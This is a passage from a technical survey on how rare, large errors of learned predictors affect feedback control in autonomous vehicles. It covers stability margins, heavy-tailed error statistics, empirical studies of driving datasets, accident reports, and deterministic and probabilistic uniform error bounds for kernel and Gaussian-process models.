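In a loop with one sensor and one actuator, an error in the sensor's scale affects stability in the same way as an error in the actuator's strength. A learned predictor that overestimated every position by 0.1% would therefore destabilise the optimal controller in this example, even though its error at 1 m from the target would be only 1 mm. LQG theory treats measurement errors as noise unrelated to the state, but this error grows with the state.

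Doyle's example is extreme, and more typical assumptions about how noise enters the same system can restore most of the margin. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that any LQG design tolerates some mismatch between model and reality, and that a small mismatch worsens performance only in proportion to its square. How much mismatch is tolerable depends on the system, which is consistent with Doyle's result. Poor margins do occur in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designs controllers for the mirror alignment of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin, so the designers added an H-infinity limit to improve it. Doyle advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design.

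### An error at a single point

Dean and Recht give an example in which a predictor has zero average error and the loop still fails. The system is x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k), where u is the control input and a is greater than 1, so any deviation grows without control. The predictor outputs the exact position everywhere between −r and r except at one point, where it outputs zero. It also outputs zero from r outwards in either direction, where the developers have not characterised it.

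In an example with a = 1.1, r = 10 m and a faulty point at 5 m, the controller sets u to the next target position minus 1.1 times the predicted position, which would put the machine exactly on target if the prediction were right. The machine starts at 0 and reaches its first target, 5 m. The next target is 4.5 m. Because the predictor outputs zero at 5 m, the controller doesn't correct for the machine's drift to 5.5 m, and the machine arrives at 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 m, the edge of the known region. From then on the target and the predictor's output are both zero, so u = 0 and the machine drifts to 11 m, 12.1 m, 13.3 m and so on. After 25 such steps it is more than 100 m from its target.

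A single point has probability zero under any continuous distribution over the region, so the mean squared error and the variance inside the region are both zero. The largest error is still 5 m, and of the guarantees described earlier, only a worst-case bound reflects it.

A machine moving at random would never land exactly on the faulty point, but a controlled machine can land there repeatedly because controllers return machines to the same states. A robot stops at the same charging station, for example, and a car follows the same lane. If the fault covered 1 mm around the 5 m mark, the root-mean-square error over the 20 m region would be about 3.5 cm, yet a machine that always stopped at that mark would meet the fault on every trip. The damage lasts only if the system is unstable without control and the predictor also fails outside the known region. In the car-following loop, by contrast,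 a single bad prediction leaves a deviation that shrinks by a tenth at every step.

Dean and Recht use a uniform bound on prediction error to limit the harm it can do. They measure performance by the largest weighted tracking deviation or control effort, and prove that prediction errors worsen it by at most the largest error times a peak gain. This holds only if the machine stays in the region where the error bound applies, so the planned path must leave enough room inside that region for the deviations that the errors cause.

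### Staying near the training data

The error of a learned predictor often grows as the machine moves away from the states in its training data, so an error can carry the machine to places where the next error is larger. Dean and colleagues give a condition under which this cycle cannot run away. It involves five quantities:

- R, the largest error at the training states themselves;
- S, the most by which the error can grow per metre of distance from a training state;
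- r, the distance within which S is valid;
- D, the largest distance from the training states that the machine would reach if every prediction were exact;
- G, the loop's peak gain from prediction errors to the machine's state.

Let d be the machine's largest distance from the training states, and E the largest prediction error along the way. The predictor's accuracy gives E ≤ R + S × d, and the controller gives d ≤ D + G × E. Substituting one into the other yields

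d ≤ (D + G × R)/(1 − G × S),

provided that G × S is less than 1. If the right-hand side is at most r, the machine never leaves the region where S is valid, and every prediction error stays below (R + S × D)/(1 − G × S). The argument isn't circular, because a prediction error affects only later states, so one can apply it step by step from the start of the trip.

In the car-following example, G is 1, because e is a tenth of the prediction error and the peak gain from e is 10. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m at the training states and grows by at most 0.5 m per metre, and that the planned path stays within 0.2 m of those states. Then d is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 m, and no prediction error exceeds 0.4 m. The guarantee holds if S is valid out to 1 m. If the error can instead grow by 0.8 m per metre, the bound on d becomes 1.5 m, which is outside the valid region, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

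Dean and colleagues prove that, for one class of systems, the requirement that G × S be less than 1 is no stricter than necessary, because some predictor that just fails it makes the target state unstable or leaves the machine unable to settle there. In the car-following example, a predictor with S = 1 may understate every deviation by its full amount. It then always outputs "no deviation", and the follower never corrects anything.

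Dean and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator, estimating position from dashboard images with either a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a system that matches visual landmarks. Controllers that satisfied the condition kept the vehicle near the training data. Ordinary LQG and ℓ1 controllers drove it away from the data until perception failed. The ℓ1 controllers failed even though they minimise a worst case, because they assume that the error bound is the same everywhere, and a small peak gain guarantees nothing once the vehicle has left the region where the bound holds.

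A limit on how fast an error changes can sometimes replace a limit on its size. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on mean squared error to predict the aerodynamic disturbance on a small drone, while limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input. In flight, a conventional observer estimates the error in the network's prediction. The observer can correct a large error if the error changes slowly, so the proof that the drone's tracking error stays bounded doesn't need a limit on the network's inaccuracy. The proof does need worst-case limits on how fast the true disturbance and the control input can change. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a real drone landing close to the ground.

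### What feedback does to a heavy tail

The best argument for judging a predictor by its variance is that feedback averages out small errors. The follower acts on only a tenth of each deviation it perceives, so a single error has little effect, and independent errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The argument is correct for independent Gaussian errors, because the deviation of the gap is then Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4.6 cm and would not reach 26 standard deviations in the lifetime of the universe.

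Ye and Tang apply an established theorem to show that if independent disturbances have a power-law tail with index α, the state of any stable linear feedback loop has a tail with the same index, so the controller changes only the tail's scale. This is because the state's deviation is a weighted sum of past disturbances, and by the one-big-jump principle a very large deviation almost always comes from a single disturbance. Feedback determines the weights, but multiplying a disturbance by a constant doesn't change the exponent of its tail.

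For the Student-t predictor with tail index 3, the probability that the deviation exceeds a large value z is therefore approximately

P(|x| > z) ≈ P(|e| > z) × (1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + …) = P(|e| > z)/(1 − 0.9³).

At z = 1.2 m, this gives about 0.26 steps an hour. The prediction error itself exceeds 1.2 m about 68 times an hour, so feedback reduces the rate by a factor of about 260. If the errors were Gaussian, such deviations would be practically impossible. A gentler controller that corrects a twentieth of the perceived deviation would reduce the rate by a further factor of about four, but it would take twice as long to respond when the car in front actually slows down. Doubling the margin reduces the rate by a factor of eight under either controller, because the tail index is still 3.

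The result covers only linear feedback. If the software limits each movement to 12 cm, a single prediction, however wrong, can displace the follower by at most 12 cm, although the displacements from several bad predictions in a row can still add up.

Feedback also makes large deviations cluster. After one very large error, the deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step, so it may remain beyond the margin for some time. Suppose an error has just pushed the deviation past a high threshold. It will still be past the threshold j steps later if it originally overshot by a factor of at least 1/0.9ʲ. For a tail index of 3, the probability of this is 0.9³ʲ. Adding these probabilities gives the average length of a cluster,

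1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + … = 1/(1 − 0.729) ≈ 3.7 steps.

The inverse of the average cluster length, 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, is called the extremal index. It is the number of clusters per exceedance, and equals 1 when exceedances occur singly. Ye and Tang derive a general formula for linear loops in which the extreme disturbances all act in one direction. If the impulse response never changes sign, the extremal index is the largest response raised to the power α, the tail index, divided by the sum of all the responses raised to the same power. Heavier tails produce longer clusters. With a tail index of 1.5, the average cluster length in this loop would be 6.8 steps.

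The 0.26 steps an hour that exceed the 1.2 m margin therefore occur in about 0.07 clusters an hour, or one every 14 hours. An hour's drive has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one such deviation, compared with 23 percent if the steps occurred independently. Ye and Tang use this correction to set a controller's margins.

These results assume that disturbances are independent from step to step, but a learned predictor's errors often aren't. The theory still applies if the errors persist in a simple way, for example if each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus an independent heavy-tailed part. Treating the current error as an extra state variable leaves only the independent parts as disturbances, and the formula then gives clusters of about 14 steps instead of 3.7. If the independent parts are scaled down so that the errors keep their standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gap's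 standard deviation rises from 4.6 cm to 14 cm. This method doesn't work when the error depends on where the machine is, as in Dean and Recht's example, because the timing of the next large error then depends on the machine's own movements.

The effect of large errors on the gap depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. The dangerous predictor described at the start is exactly right 99 times in 100 and otherwise wrong by 2 m. One such error moves the follower by only 20 cm, and independent errors almost never come close enough together to push the gap 1.2 m from its desired length. But if fog causes nine errors in a row in the same direction, the deviation passes 1.2 m in less than a second.

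## Do learned predictors make rare, large errors in practice?

Large errors have three main sources: ordinary noise that occasionally produces an extreme value, outright failures such as missing a car, and conditions that the training data did not include. Studies of recorded driving contain examples of all three. Only measurement can show how often large errors occur and whether they occur consecutively, but few recordings are long enough to capture errors that occur once in a million predictions.

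### Errors in predicted movement

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured the errors of neural networks that predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. The networks also predict the standard deviation of their own error. Chen and colleagues divided each error by this predicted standard deviation and fitted a curve to the results. According to the curve, the error exceeds z predicted standard deviations with probability

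(1 + z/a)^(−α),

where a sets the scale and α is the tail index. The table shows five sets of recordings of automated cars. All columns follow from the fitted curves, and "actual σ" is the standard deviation of the curve itself, not the network's estimate.

| Recordings | Tail index | Errors beyond 5 predicted σ | Errors beyond 5 actual σ | Margin for 1 in a billion, in actual σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
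| Argoverse 2 | 1.2 | 0.9% | σ is infinite | σ is infinite |
| Central Ohio | 2.6 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1,900 |
| Waymo | 4.3 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 230 |
| CATS | 8.9 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 48 |
| MicroSimACC | 24 | 21% | 0.1% | 22 |
| Gaussian, for comparison | none | 0.00006% | 0.00006% | 6.1 |

Chen and colleagues report that errors beyond 5σ are about 70,000 times as common as a Gaussian predicts, averaged over all their datasets. Much of this gap seems to arise because the predicted standard deviations are too small, by a factor of two for the Waymo recordings and almost five for MicroSimACC. When σ is the actual standard deviation of the errors, those beyond 5σ are still roughly 2,500 to 7,500 times as common as under a Gaussian in the four datasets where σ is finite.

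The evidence against a Gaussian is therefore strong, but the evidence for a heavy tail is mixed. Even an exponential tail would put about 1,500 times as many errors beyond 5σ as a Gaussian does, and the MicroSimACC curve is close to exponential. Tail indices of 1.2 and 24 require very different safety margins, although Chen and colleagues describe their law as uniform across datasets. Argoverse 2, which has the heaviest tail of the automated-car datasets, also has the poorest fit. The margins in the last column are extrapolated far beyond the data, and the largest correspond to accelerations that no car could reach.

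Chen and colleagues also simulated traffic, drawing each driver's deviations from either a Gaussian or the curve they had fitted. With the Gaussian, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real rate of around two per million miles implies about 70. The fitted curve produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which is statistically consistent with the real rate. Part of the improvement may come from the curve's wider spread rather than its tail.

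*MMCAformer* (2026) reports errors much like those of the Student-t predictor in the car-following example. It predicts traffic speeds on several freeways, and on each one a Student-t distribution with fewer than 3 degrees of freedom fits the errors better than a Gaussian. However, these are errors in predicting the speed of traffic rather than the movement of a single car, and a vehicle's controller does not act on traffic speed ten times a second.

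A pooled set of errors can also look heavy-tailed because it mixes easy and difficult situations. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two predictors of vehicle paths on three public datasets (ApolloScape, nuScenes and NGSIM). They found that the logarithm of the average distance between predicted and true positions fit two overlapping bell curves well. The curve for larger errors accounted for 5.9 to 42.3 percent of cases, depending on the predictor and dataset. Each bell curve in the logarithm corresponds to a lognormal distribution of the error itself, whose tail is heavier than an exponential's but eventually thinner than any power law's.

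Guo and Su's results also contradict the assumption that successive errors are independent. In NGSIM, which covers highways, errors stayed small for long periods, with episodes of larger errors when vehicles changed lanes or merged. In the city recordings, errors switched between small and large frequently and abruptly. The number of nearby vehicles and their speeds hardly changed when a switch occurred, so a car could not have used either as a warning.

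### Errors in estimated position

In *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu and Campbell (2025) tested a system that estimates a car's position by matching its camera image to stored images with known locations. On a 15 km route from the Ithaca365 dataset, the average error was 2.7 m in sunshine, 5.9 m in snow and 25.6 m at night. The errors in snow and at night had long tails that Gaussian models did not capture.

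Wu and Campbell then used a filter to combine successive estimates and drew a region around each result that should contain the true position 99.7 percent of the time. With an earlier error model, the region contained the true position 94 percent of the time in sunshine, 92 percent in snow and 87 percent at night. Their own model, a mixture of three Gaussians, raised the night figure to almost 98 percent when the filter used the full mixture. Even then, the true position fell outside the region about eight times as often as it should have.

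Discarding measurements that lie too far from the filter's current estimate is a common defence against large errors, but it can make them worse. When the filter with the earlier error model discarded measurements that should have occurred less than 1 percent of the time, it rejected a quarter of all measurements and its average error at night rose from 14 m to 114 m. With a stricter threshold in snow, it rejected 82 percent and its average error exceeded 8 km. This is probably because correct measurements look like outliers once the estimate has drifted. The mixture model kept the night error near 3 m with the 1 percent threshold, but it also failed badly with the stricter one.

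Other studies find errors that are close to Gaussian. *UQ-Loc* (2026) trains a network to predict 3D coordinates for lidar points, which a car can use to work out its position. At every level from 5 to 95 percent, the predicted Gaussian regions contained close to the intended share of errors, though the network was slightly overconfident. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared vehicle movements extracted from aerial video with known movements, and the speed errors passed standard tests for a Gaussian shape. In *Accurate Visual Localization for Automotive Applications* (2019), combining image matching with an estimate of the camera's motion gave approximately Gaussian errors around 5 m. A vision system for landing aircraft, described in the section on aviation, also has nearly Gaussian errors.

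These results are good evidence about typical errors but much weaker evidence about extreme ones. A check that stops at the 95 percent level can't distinguish a Gaussian from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because the two differ little at 2σ. Passing a normality test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from a Gaussian. Many studies stop at lower percentiles. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) uses the 90th percentile to describe the error tail, but at ten estimates a second, errors exceed it once a second on average.

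Errors can also have a nonzero mean, contrary to the Gaussian model that engineers assume. *Feature Tracks are not Zero-Mean Gaussian* (2023) examined how accurately software follows points from one camera image to the next, and concluded that the errors are rarely Gaussian with mean zero. In a feedback loop, errors with a nonzero mean do not cancel out.

### Missed objects

A missed car has no predicted position, so it doesn't contribute to the average position error. Benchmarks commonly pair each detection with a real object only if their centres are within 2 m of each other. A car that the detector places 2.1 m from its true position therefore counts as missed. This rule removes every position error above 2 m from the statistics, so a table of position errors for matched detections can't show a heavy tail. *TRIM* (2026) points out that the planner, which decides the self-driving car's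 path, also gets no sign that a car was missed.

Most systems can tolerate briefly missing an object because a tracker retains objects detected in earlier images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The time before a miss becomes dangerous can be much shorter. In highway simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car in front disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

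The danger therefore depends on how likely misses are to follow one another. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that processes 20 images a second and misses an obstacle in 1 percent of them. The paper puts the probability of a crash that requires a full second of misses at 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰.

They also built a perception error model, which imitates a camera-based detector's errors without processing any images. It uses information such as an obstacle's type, its distance and how much of it is hidden to predict whether the detector will find it. They estimated a crash probability of about 5 in 10¹⁵ by using this model in a braking simulation. Both calculations multiply the probabilities of separate misses. The simulation lets those probabilities change with the distance between the cars,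 but neither calculation includes a lasting cause of misses, such as fog.

In recorded driving data, detectors have missed objects for much longer runs of frames than independent errors would be likely to produce. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, tested three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one Argoverse 2 recording, a detector that combines camera and lidar data missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or 160 successive frames. This detector found 56 percent of cars in the dataset. If it had missed each car independently in each frame with probability 0.44, the probability of missing a given car in 160 successive frames would have been about 1 in 10⁵⁷.

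A detector that misses an object in one image tends to miss it in the next, because the cause of the miss is still present. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that detectors are more likely to miss pedestrians who are standing, sitting or lying down than those who are moving. Someone sitting at the roadside in one image is usually still there in the next.

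Some models allow for this persistence. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, assume that a car overlooks a hazard for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is at an intersection. They derived these values from earlier work with driving data. If the durations are exponentially distributed, the probability that a miss lasts at least 16 seconds is 2 in a billion for the shortest average and 4 in a thousand for the longest. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, assume that a detector switches at random between working and missing, and that its measurements have Gaussian noise. They prove that the car's mean squared deviation stays bounded. Their result depends on both assumptions and doesn't limit the largest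 deviation.

Most misses are harmless. Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard each error would force a car to brake or steer, and 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their danger thresholds. On nuScenes, about 90 percent of the missed cars that appeared to require severe braking were outside the test car's path, typically by more than 20 m. Even the car that went undetected for 16 seconds would have required braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared, well short of an emergency stop. The average across missed cars was between 2.0 and 2.5 metres per second squared, but the worst miss reached the assumed physical limit of 10 for every system on both datasets.

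Public recordings are too short to measure how often dangerous misses occur. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the nuScenes validation set contains 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure the rate of an event that happens once an hour. The labels that researchers treat as ground truth also contain errors. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found labels displaced along the direction of travel, with larger displacements for faster vehicles, so some apparent prediction errors are labelling errors.

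### Unfamiliar conditions and misleading scores

*SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests detectors in scenes with emergency vehicles, such as a fast ambulance passing through stop-and-go traffic. The detectors placed vehicles with an average error of about 0.55 m, but their average velocity error exceeded 3.1 m/s, far above typical values on nuScenes. After checking for mistakes in units and coordinates, the researchers attributed the difference to traffic whose speeds were unlike those in the training data. A planner that extrapolates from a velocity with a 3.1 m/s error would misplace the other vehicle by 3.1 m after one second.

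The nuScenes detection score, a common benchmark measure, can hide large errors. Half of the score measures how reliably a detector finds objects. The other half, according to the formula in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), comes from average errors in properties such as position and velocity, with each average capped at 1. A detector with an average velocity error of 3.1 metres per second therefore gets the same score as one with an error of 1 or 30, if they are otherwise equal. The paper proposes measuring how much a detector's errors change the paths that a learned planner considers likely.

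Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for perception errors that score well but still make a planner fail. They tested two planners in a driving simulator, in five scenarios such as overtaking a parked vehicle. Their method first removes one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to find which absences cause a collision. It then looks for the shortest disappearance that still causes one. Finally, it restores detections at random, adds small position errors, and keeps any change that raises the score without preventing the failure. The search found errors with very high scores that made the planners break driving rules. Similar inputs did not generally cause a failure, which suggests that such errors would seldom arise by chance and that random testing would probably miss them.

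*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) searched for harmful errors only among those that real detectors plausibly make. Its perception error model imitates three camera-based detectors, including their tendency to report one object twice or to misplace several neighbouring objects together. Choosing the most harmful of these errors raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85 percent. This shows that plausible errors can be dangerous, but not how often dangerous ones occur.

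Averages can hide improvements as well as failures. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) tested a method for correcting predicted paths on three predictors. The method changed almost nothing in the easier 60 to 70 percent of scenes, but the improvement in the worst tenth was 9 to 19 times the average improvement. A large error is not necessarily dangerous, so *SAIL* (2026) treats prediction error and collision risk as separate properties when it selects difficult cases for training.

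### What accident reports add

Accidents show how a bad prediction can lead to harm, but they can't show how often prediction errors occur or how their sizes are distributed. Regulators investigate the cases that ended badly and rarely have a count of the errors that did no damage. Manufacturers' reports also describe the fault as the manufacturer understands it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each switch, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, and it often predicted that she would stay where she was. If a pedestrian is walking at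 a normal pace, such a prediction is wrong by about 3.5 m, roughly the width of a lane, after 2.5 seconds.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had included to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB found that the system's design did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which they often do. The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, so the prediction error was only one of several failures.

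In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour, injuring no one. Cruise filed a recall report covering 300 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in which it said that its software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. The robotaxi had detected both halves of the bus before the rear half blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the rear half's movement from that of the hidden front half, so the robotaxi braked too late when the bus slowed. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, but the combination of a hidden front half and a slowing rear half was unusual.

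An accident in Phoenix that December involved a much rarer situation, in which a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a traffic lane and a turning lane. A Waymo robotaxi mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. No one was hurt. In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 444 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collisions to the persistent mismatch between the directions the tow truck and the pickup faced. The second collision shows that errors can be dependent across a fleet as well as over time. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so adding more of them doesn't provide independent protection.

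In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached its path from the side and then stopped. The robotaxi's software had predicted that the car would keep moving, and steered to avoid it accordingly. The robotaxi then braked hard, but too late to avoid the collision. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and told NHTSA that the software could mispredict the movement of other cars in such situations. Drivers pull up to a road and stop every day, so the situation was ordinary, even if the exact timing and speed were unusual.

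An average error over all traffic would probably not have revealed any of these faults. Suppose a test contains a million predictions with a root-mean-square error of 50 cm, and developers add a hundred predictions about backwards-facing towed vehicles, each wrong by 4 m. The root-mean-square error rises to 50.2 cm, a change that developers could easily mistake for chance. The average error for these vehicles alone would be 4 m, but developers would find it only if they thought to test them separately.

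## Can the largest error of a learned function be bounded in advance?

Engineers can always bound the error by clipping predictions to the sensors' range. If that range is 200 m, clipping limits the error to 200 m, and always predicting 100 m limits it to 100 m. Both bounds are too large for a car with a safety margin of 1.2 m. A smaller bound requires some knowledge of the function being learned, because a finite set of measurements doesn't determine the function's values between the measured points.

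### A slope limit and dense samples

The simplest knowledge of this kind is a limit on slope. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

Suppose a distorted range sensor gives readings between 0 and 100 m, and a learned function converts each reading into a distance. The true distance changes by at most 1.5 m per metre of reading, and so does the predicted distance. Engineers test the function at readings 0.2 m apart and find errors of at most 0.1 m. Any other reading is within 0.1 m of a tested one. Between the two, the true distance can change by at most 0.15 m and the prediction by at most 0.15 m. If they change in opposite directions, the error reaches 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.4 m, and it can't be larger. In general,

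largest error ≤ e₀ + (L₁ + L₂) × r,

where e₀ is the largest error at the samples, L₁ and L₂ are the slope limits of the true and learned functions, and r is the largest distance from any input to the nearest sample. For a bound of 1.2 m, r can be as large as 0.37 m, so 137 evenly spaced samples are enough.

Engineers can calculate a slope limit for the learned function from its parameters, or impose one during training, but they have to assume one for the true function. Samples can disprove that assumption but not confirm it, because the true function may have a narrow spike between two of them.

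The formula also becomes useless if either function is very steep. The predictor in Dean and Recht's earlier example, which is wrong at a single point, has no finite Lipschitz constant. If its output instead fell from 5 m to zero over half a millimetre, the slope would be 10,000, and a bound of 1.2 m would require samples about 0.2 mm apart.

### Kernel methods

Kernel methods use all the samples at once and assume more about the function. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the similarity of two inputs, typically from 1 for identical inputs to almost 0 for distant ones. The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Each kernel also defines a norm, a measure of complexity that is large for functions that vary strongly or abruptly.

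Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, assume that the norm of the unknown function f is at most a known number Γ, and that no measurement is wrong by more than a known amount. If the measurements are exact, the simplest function s that passes through all of them satisfies

|s(x) − f(x)| ≤ P(x) × √(Γ² − ‖s‖²)

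at every input x. The factor P(x) depends only on where the measurements are. It is zero at each of them and grows with distance. The square root measures how much complexity f may have beyond what the data already require.

For example, take the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), set Γ to 2 m, and suppose f is measured to be 1 m at x = 0 and x = 1. Halfway between them, the prediction is 1.10 m and the bound on its error is 0.29 m. Far from both measurements, the prediction is close to zero and the bound is 1.66 m. With this Γ, the slope of f never exceeds 2 m per unit of x. But a slope limit alone would allow any value from 0 to 2 m at the halfway point. The kernel bound is much tighter because a limit on the norm also restricts how quickly the slope can change.

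Measurement noise widens the bound. If each measurement in the example may be wrong by up to 5 cm, the bound at the halfway point rises from 0.29 m to 0.35 m. Maddalena and colleagues add another term for predictors that smooth the data instead of passing through every point.

These bounds are deterministic, so they always hold if the assumptions are true. The difficult assumption is that Γ is at least as large as the norm of the true function. With exact data, the norm of the fitted function never exceeds that of the true one, so an engineer can use measurements to prove that Γ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

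### From posterior variance to a uniform bound

A Gaussian process is a closely related model that treats the unknown function as random, with values at any set of inputs following a joint Gaussian distribution. After training, it gives a prediction and a posterior variance for every input. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the posterior variance depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their results. A small posterior variance is therefore evidence that the prediction is right only if the model's assumptions hold.

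Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that the function really is a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. They then turn the posterior standard deviation into a uniform bound in three steps:

1. At any one input, the error exceeds √β posterior standard deviations with probability at most e^(−β/2).
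2. On a grid of M inputs, the probability that this happens anywhere is at most M times as large. Setting β = 2 ln(M/δ) keeps it below δ.
3. Between grid points, slope limits on the true and learned functions, and a limit on how fast the posterior standard deviation changes, add a small term. A finer grid makes this term smaller.

For a grid of 1,000 inputs and δ = 1 percent, √β is 4.8. For a billion inputs it is only 7.1, because Gaussian tails are thin. The grid can therefore be fine enough to make the extra term negligible.

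The bound holds at every input simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability depends on the chosen kernel. If the real function is rougher than typical draws from the model, the posterior variance may be far too small. Lederer and colleagues object to bounds that require a limit on the norm, because the constants are hard to calculate and engineers often replace them with guesses. Their method requires a limit on the unknown function's slope, which can come from simple physics or from the Gaussian process assumption.

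### Noise that isn't Gaussian

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, May 2026) extends uniform bounds to several other kinds of noise. It again assumes a known limit on the norm and splits the error into two parts. The first comes from gaps in the data and is at most the norm limit times the part of the posterior standard deviation that those gaps cause. The second comes from measurement noise, and its bound depends on what engineers know about that noise.

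If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the multiplier on the noise term again depends on the number of grid points, M, only through its logarithm. For δ = 1 percent, the multiplier is 5.1 with 1,000 grid points and 7.3 with a billion. Exponential tails also give a logarithmic dependence. If engineers know only the variance, the proof has to use Chebyshev's inequality at every grid point, and the multiplier becomes √(2M/δ), which is 447 for 1,000 points and 447,000 for a billion.

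Teutsch and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulated control problem with one state variable:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) − 1 + f(x(k)).

The controller has to learn f from noisy measurements. It must choose an input u between −2.05 and 2.05 that keeps the next state at or above 0.05x(k) for every f that the error bound allows. The noise was skewed, with exponential tails and a standard deviation of only 0.014. After 1,000 measurements, the bound for exponential tails let the controller guarantee the requirement at 71.6 percent of the test states. The variance-only bound never allowed this guarantee at any state. A third bound, which discards extreme measurements, allowed it at some states early on but at none after 50 measurements.

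The limit on the norm in this experiment implies that f is never below −1. A controller that used only this fact, without learning anything, could guarantee the requirement at about 53 percent of the test states. The variance-only bound did worse than this, though clipping it at −1 would have raised its share to about 53 percent. Learning with the better bound guaranteed the requirement at about 72 percent of the states. A controller that knew f exactly could meet it at every test state.

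### How much data a uniform bound needs

The 137 samples in the range-sensor example cover one dimension. The same spacing requires about 19,000 samples in two dimensions and 2.6 million in three. In six dimensions, enough to describe the position and orientation of a drone, it requires 6.6 trillion, which would take 21,000 years to collect at ten per second.

Dean and Recht derive similar growth for their camera-based predictor, which estimates position by averaging the recorded positions of training images that resemble the current one. Let γ be the largest difference at which two images still count as similar. Increasing γ includes images taken at other positions, which causes an error proportional to γ, but decreasing it leaves fewer images to average, so noise in the recorded positions affects the estimate more. With T training images and p position dimensions, their bound on the error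 from this noise is proportional to T^(−1/4) × γ^(−p/4). The two error terms balance when γ is proportional to T^(−1/(p+4)).

From this they prove that the controller's worst-case cost exceeds that of a controller with perfect perception by at most an amount proportional to

(σ/T)^(1/(p+4)),

where σ here reflects the noise in the recorded positions. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the data requirement then grows as follows.

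| Dimensions p | Example | Data to halve the bound | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance along a lane | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 2 | Position on a map | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 3 | Position in the air | 128 times | 10 million times |
| 6 | Position and orientation | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

By comparison, reducing the uncertainty in an estimated average error by a factor of 10 normally takes 100 times as much data, regardless of the number of dimensions.

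The true requirement is probably lower than the table shows. The proof uses only about the square root of the number of similar images that engineers should expect to have. Using them all would change the exponent to 1/(p+2), so halving the bound would take 8 times as much data in one dimension and 256 times as much in six. The data needed would still grow exponentially with p.

The amount of training data needed depends on p, the number of dimensions of the position, which is only 2 even though each simulated camera image consists of 360,000 numbers. The size of the image doesn't matter because Dean and Recht assume that each position always produces the same image. On a real road, the image also depends on the weather, the angle of the sun and the other vehicles, and each of these adds dimensions that the training data would have to cover.

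### Verifying a trained network

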